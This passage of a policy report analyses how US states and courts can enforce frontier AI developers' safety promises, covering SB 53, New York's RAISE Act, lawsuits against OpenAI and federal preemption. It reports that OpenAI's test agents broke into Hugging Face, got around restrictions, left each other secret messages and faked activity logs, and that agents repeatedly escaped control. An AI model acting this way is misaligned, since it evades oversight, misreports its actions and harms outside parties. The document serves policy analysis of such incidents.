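| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The new office could matter more than the shorter deadline. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office will administer the act, enforce some of its provisions, and have the power to write rules. If developers disagree about what a framework must contain, New York officials can settle the question themselves, while California officials would usually have to wait for a court or the legislature.

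Illinois has gone further on outside testing. CSIS reports that its SB 315 requires third-party evaluation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts it as the third enacted state law on frontier AI, after California's and New York's.

### The first tests of SB 53

No case under SB 53 has become public, but a nonprofit watchdog, the Midas Project, has accused OpenAI several times of breaking it. The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI disputed it and said the relevant wording in its own framework was ambiguous, according to Nolan (2026).

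The later accusation is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to assess each new model for four risks (hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign a tier from one to three for each. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) found no tiers in the documents for any of the major models OpenAI had released since then. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project points out that this policy includes no assessment for loss of control.

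OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. If so, it kept the promise in its framework, but SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a summary of the results. If OpenAI assigned none, it would have to argue that the older assessments were enough. Stelling and colleagues warn that it is legally unclear what counts as a company violating its own framework. A court ruling on this dispute would help settle that.

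SB 53's duty to report incidents had a harder test in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California, New York and Illinois all use the same four definitions of a "critical safety incident". Three of these definitions require actual harm, such as an injury or more than $1 billion in damage. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) goes through the conditions of the fourth definition, all of which an incident must meet.

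1. **The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** The agents did get around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may simply have used every means available to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
2. **It did so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.** This was arguably true. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills but had apparently not planned for an attack on a real company.
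3. **The incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.** This was the hardest condition to meet, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

On 10 August a state official, Jonathan Snow, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The independent investigation later that month found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings strengthen the case on the first condition but not on the third.

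Arnold and Llerena point out that reports are supposed to help officials judge how dangerous an event was, so the duty to report shouldn't depend on officials already knowing that. They would require a report whenever an incident is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in a dangerous field or shows that safeguards failed. They also want officials to have the power to investigate, because a report under SB 53 has to contain little more than a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies.

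State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after several members of Congress called the concerns behind it hypothetical. Nobody can know whether an audit would have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

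### Treating a broken promise as deception

Consumer protection law in the United States generally prohibits businesses from misleading people about things that matter to them. It applies to AI companies whether or not they have signed anything. If a developer falsely announced in January 2027 that an independent auditor had checked its controls, as promised in the White House accord, a state could sue over the announcement even though the accord has no penalties.

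Facebook's privacy promises to its users led to enforceable duties. In 2012 the company settled federal charges that it had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly let others see it. The settlement came with a binding order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order, one of the largest penalties in the history of consumer protection.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used this route to sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The suit's second claim, that OpenAI created a public nuisance by interfering with rights that a whole community shares, doesn't depend on any promise.

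Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety work. The state says the company told investigators about more than 80 cases in which agents escaped its control during tests, but had made only 27 public (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). California still has to prove these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

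OpenAI's reply may help against the nuisance claim, since it suggests the problem is hard to avoid. It is less relevant to the deception claim. Other developers may have lost control of their agents just as often, but that does not show whether OpenAI described its own record accurately.

The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. Those penalties would total $265,000 if the court counted 53 undisclosed incidents as the violations, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled Californians.

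The investigation has already shown one advantage of legal powers over voluntary cooperation. The outside researchers OpenAI invited to examine the hack could look at only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to study whether the company's safeguards had worked. On 30 September, Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, which the company can contest in court but whose terms it cannot set.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. The complaint has ten counts, including deceptive practices, fraud, negligence and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). The state accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). No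 court is known to have ruled on whether any of these allegations are true.

On 28 September Florida went much further and asked the court to halt the development of OpenAI's models. Its attorney general argued that the company could not properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). OpenAI released another model in November, so the request had evidently not stopped the company by then.

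The main weakness of deception law is that it covers what a company says more than what it does. A promise to develop AI "responsibly" is too vague for a court to find false. Breaking a specific promise isn't automatically deception, because the company may have intended to keep it at the time. The state's case is much stronger if the company kept advertising a safeguard after dropping it. A developer that says nothing about safety is hard to pursue under deception law, even if its models are dangerous.

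### Using guidelines as evidence of reasonable care

In a negligence case, the injured person generally has to show that the company owed them a duty of care and that its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. Judges and juries often know little about a specialised industry, so they look at what other companies do. A guideline that most of the industry has adopted can be good evidence of what is reasonable, even for a company that never signed it.

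Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test and deletes a hospital's appointment records. The hospital could point out that the industry's guidelines recommend isolating such tests from the internet and that four competitors do so. The developer would then have to explain why it hadn't isolated its test. If the developer had also promised isolation in its own framework, that would be further evidence that it knew about the risk and considered the precaution practical.

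A court can find a company negligent even if it followed its industry's custom. The best-known American precedent is a 1932 case about two tugboats, including the *T. J. Hooper*, that lost their barges in a storm. Neither had a working radio to receive weather warnings. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer could therefore be held liable even if it followed a weak guideline that every competitor had signed, although following the guideline would probably help its defence.

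A statute can also strengthen a negligence case, because in many states breaking a safety law counts as evidence of carelessness. Under SB 53, the law's duties do not limit anyone's rights under other laws, so complying with it does not make a company immune from lawsuits.

But like product liability, negligence law does little about a developer that skips a test if no harm results. Causation can also be very hard to prove if, for example, a criminal used three different models to plan an attack. Florida's suit includes a negligence count, but a ruling on a chatbot's effects on its users may do little to clarify what counts as reasonable care in testing frontier models.

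### Congress and the attempts to override state law

Congress has passed no equivalent of SB 53. On 29 September 2026, the day the companies signed the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner tried to pass his bill for an AI Safety Board without the usual Senate debate and votes, and Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to Roll Call. One objection is enough to block that procedure. The bill can still pass, but Warner would need time on the Senate's calendar and enough votes, which is much harder.

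The administration sent its own plan to Congress in March. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) reproduces the text, which recommends that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could not regulate AI development or penalise developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. The plan also recommends that Congress create no new federal body to write rules for AI, so a safety board with that power would conflict with it.

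The framework would leave in place laws that apply to everyone, including laws against fraud and laws that protect consumers and children. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably be overridden, because they deal mostly with how companies develop frontier models. California's deception claim against OpenAI has a better chance of surviving, because the Unfair Competition Law covers every kind of business. Florida's request to halt development looks like something the framework is meant to prevent, even though it relies on general laws.

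There is a reasonable case for one national rule, because a model is the same in Texas as in California and filing the same report on three schedules does not make it safer. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that federal regulation would be better and proposed an institute with power over how companies train their models. But the White House framework leaves most of the work to existing agencies and "industry-led standards". If Congress removed the state laws without replacing their duties, developers' safety frameworks would be voluntary again in the United States.

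Earlier attempts to override state law have had limited success. In 2025 Congress considered including a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill, then dropped it. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). According to CSIS, the order also created a task force to sue states and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs Congress to act or a court to agree with it. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026.

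Under SB 53, California can accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a Pentagon contract could in principle free a company from one of its duties.

The administration sometimes imposes binding restrictions without waiting for Congress. CSIS reports that in June 2026 it used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Existing law evidently lets it restrict a model quickly when it sees a threat to national security, but such a restriction is very different from a standing duty that every developer can read in advance.

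### Whether to write today's practice into law

One argument for making current practice compulsory is that such bills can pass. CSIS compared six state bills with the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine texts require companies to assess risks, reduce them, and write and publish a safety framework. The bills that stayed close to what companies already did became law, while the stricter SB 1047 failed. A company also can't easily call a duty unworkable after performing it for two years.

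The other argument is that a modest law now may lead to a better one later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes a dilemma about evidence. If legislators act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, people may get hurt. SB 53 is meant to help by making companies disclose what they do and letting officials check. The report recommends that California go further by improving its ability to evaluate models and ensuring that it learns of serious incidents. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives SB 53's reports, so they know the subject well but are not entirely independent.

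So far, California's SB 53 has produced less evidence than its supporters hoped. The state's first annual summary of reported incidents isn't due until 2027, and it will leave out events like the Hugging Face hack unless someone reported them voluntarily. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

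Critics can also object that today's practice isn't good enough to write into law. Most safety frameworks are vague, and according to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. If companies comply by following frameworks too vague to break, politicians may still feel they have dealt with the problem, which would make a stronger law harder to pass.

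Rules also become outdated quickly, especially fixed compute thresholds, which critics had already objected to in SB 1047 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Another Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) suggests regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models, much as governments regulate banks and insurers, rather than classifying individual models. SB 53 partly does this through its revenue threshold, but the threshold misses start-ups with plenty of investment and few customers.

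Companies may promise less once their promises are legally binding. Suppose one developer promises ten safety tests and runs nine, while another promises five and runs all five. Only the first developer has broken the law, even though it ran more tests. Its lawyers will probably advise it to promise no more than nine next year.

There are some signs of this caution. OpenAI and Anthropic now keep separate documents for regulators alongside their voluntary policies, perhaps to limit what they can be sued over, or perhaps because laws in different places require different things. xAI weakened its framework in August 2025, before SB 53 became law, so companies also retreat from promises for other reasons.

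Arnold and Llerena also warn that if a company must report the results of any risk assessment but the law sets no minimum for the assessment, the company has a reason to do a shallow one or none. SB 53 comes close to creating this incentive for models that companies use internally. Developers must send the state summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from such use, and their own frameworks determine how thorough the assessment is.

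A legislature can reduce these problems by setting a minimum that doesn't depend on what each company promises. If the law required every developer to run seven tests, the one that promised five would have to do more, and the one that promised ten could cut back only to seven. Legislators could also penalize missing the minimum more heavily than breaking an extra promise, so that companies would risk less by promising more than the law requires. They would have to choose the seven tests carefully, though, and let a regulator replace any that stopped working.

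SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a change to its framework and the reason for it. A developer could therefore loosen a rule on 1 March, release a model the next day and argue that it had until 31 March to explain the change publicly. Requiring notice before a looser rule takes effect would prevent this and place little burden on a careful developer.

It seems sensible to make companies publish frameworks and report incidents now, because these duties cost little and will still be useful if the technology changes. Writing a particular test or compute threshold into a statute would be riskier unless a regulator could update it. New York's approach is better than California's in this respect, if its new office hires people who understand frontier models.

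### Questions for choosing a route

A drafter who wants to make a voluntary promise enforceable can work through these questions in order. The example is the accord's promise to hire an outside auditor.

1. **Would existing law already cover the breach?** If a company falsely claims to have an auditor, a state can sue for deception now. If it hires one, gives it no access and says nothing untrue, deception law probably won't help.
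2. **Can the public afford to wait for harm?** Negligence law may be enough for small, traceable injuries that a company can pay for. Audits are meant to prevent disasters, so they need a duty that applies beforehand.
3. **Do experts agree on what companies should do?** If they do, the law can set the requirement itself. There is no settled method for auditing a frontier model yet, so a statute could require the audit, the auditor's independence and its access, and leave the method to a regulator.
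4. **Could a company comply by promising less?** A law that only enforced each company's own audit plan would reward the thinnest plan. The statute should therefore state which models and records every audit must cover.
5. **Who would find out about a breach?** Employees and auditors will usually know first, so the law should protect them when they report it and give officials the power to demand documents.
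6. **Would the penalty exceed what a company saves?** An audit with good access might cost $1 million, and delaying a release for it could cost much more. A maximum penalty of $1 million would then be too low, and an order to stop offering the model might work better.
7. **Which government can act, and would its law survive?** A federal law would cover the whole country, but Congress may not pass one soon. A state can act sooner, as Illinois has on outside evaluation, but should expect Congress or the administration to try to override the result.
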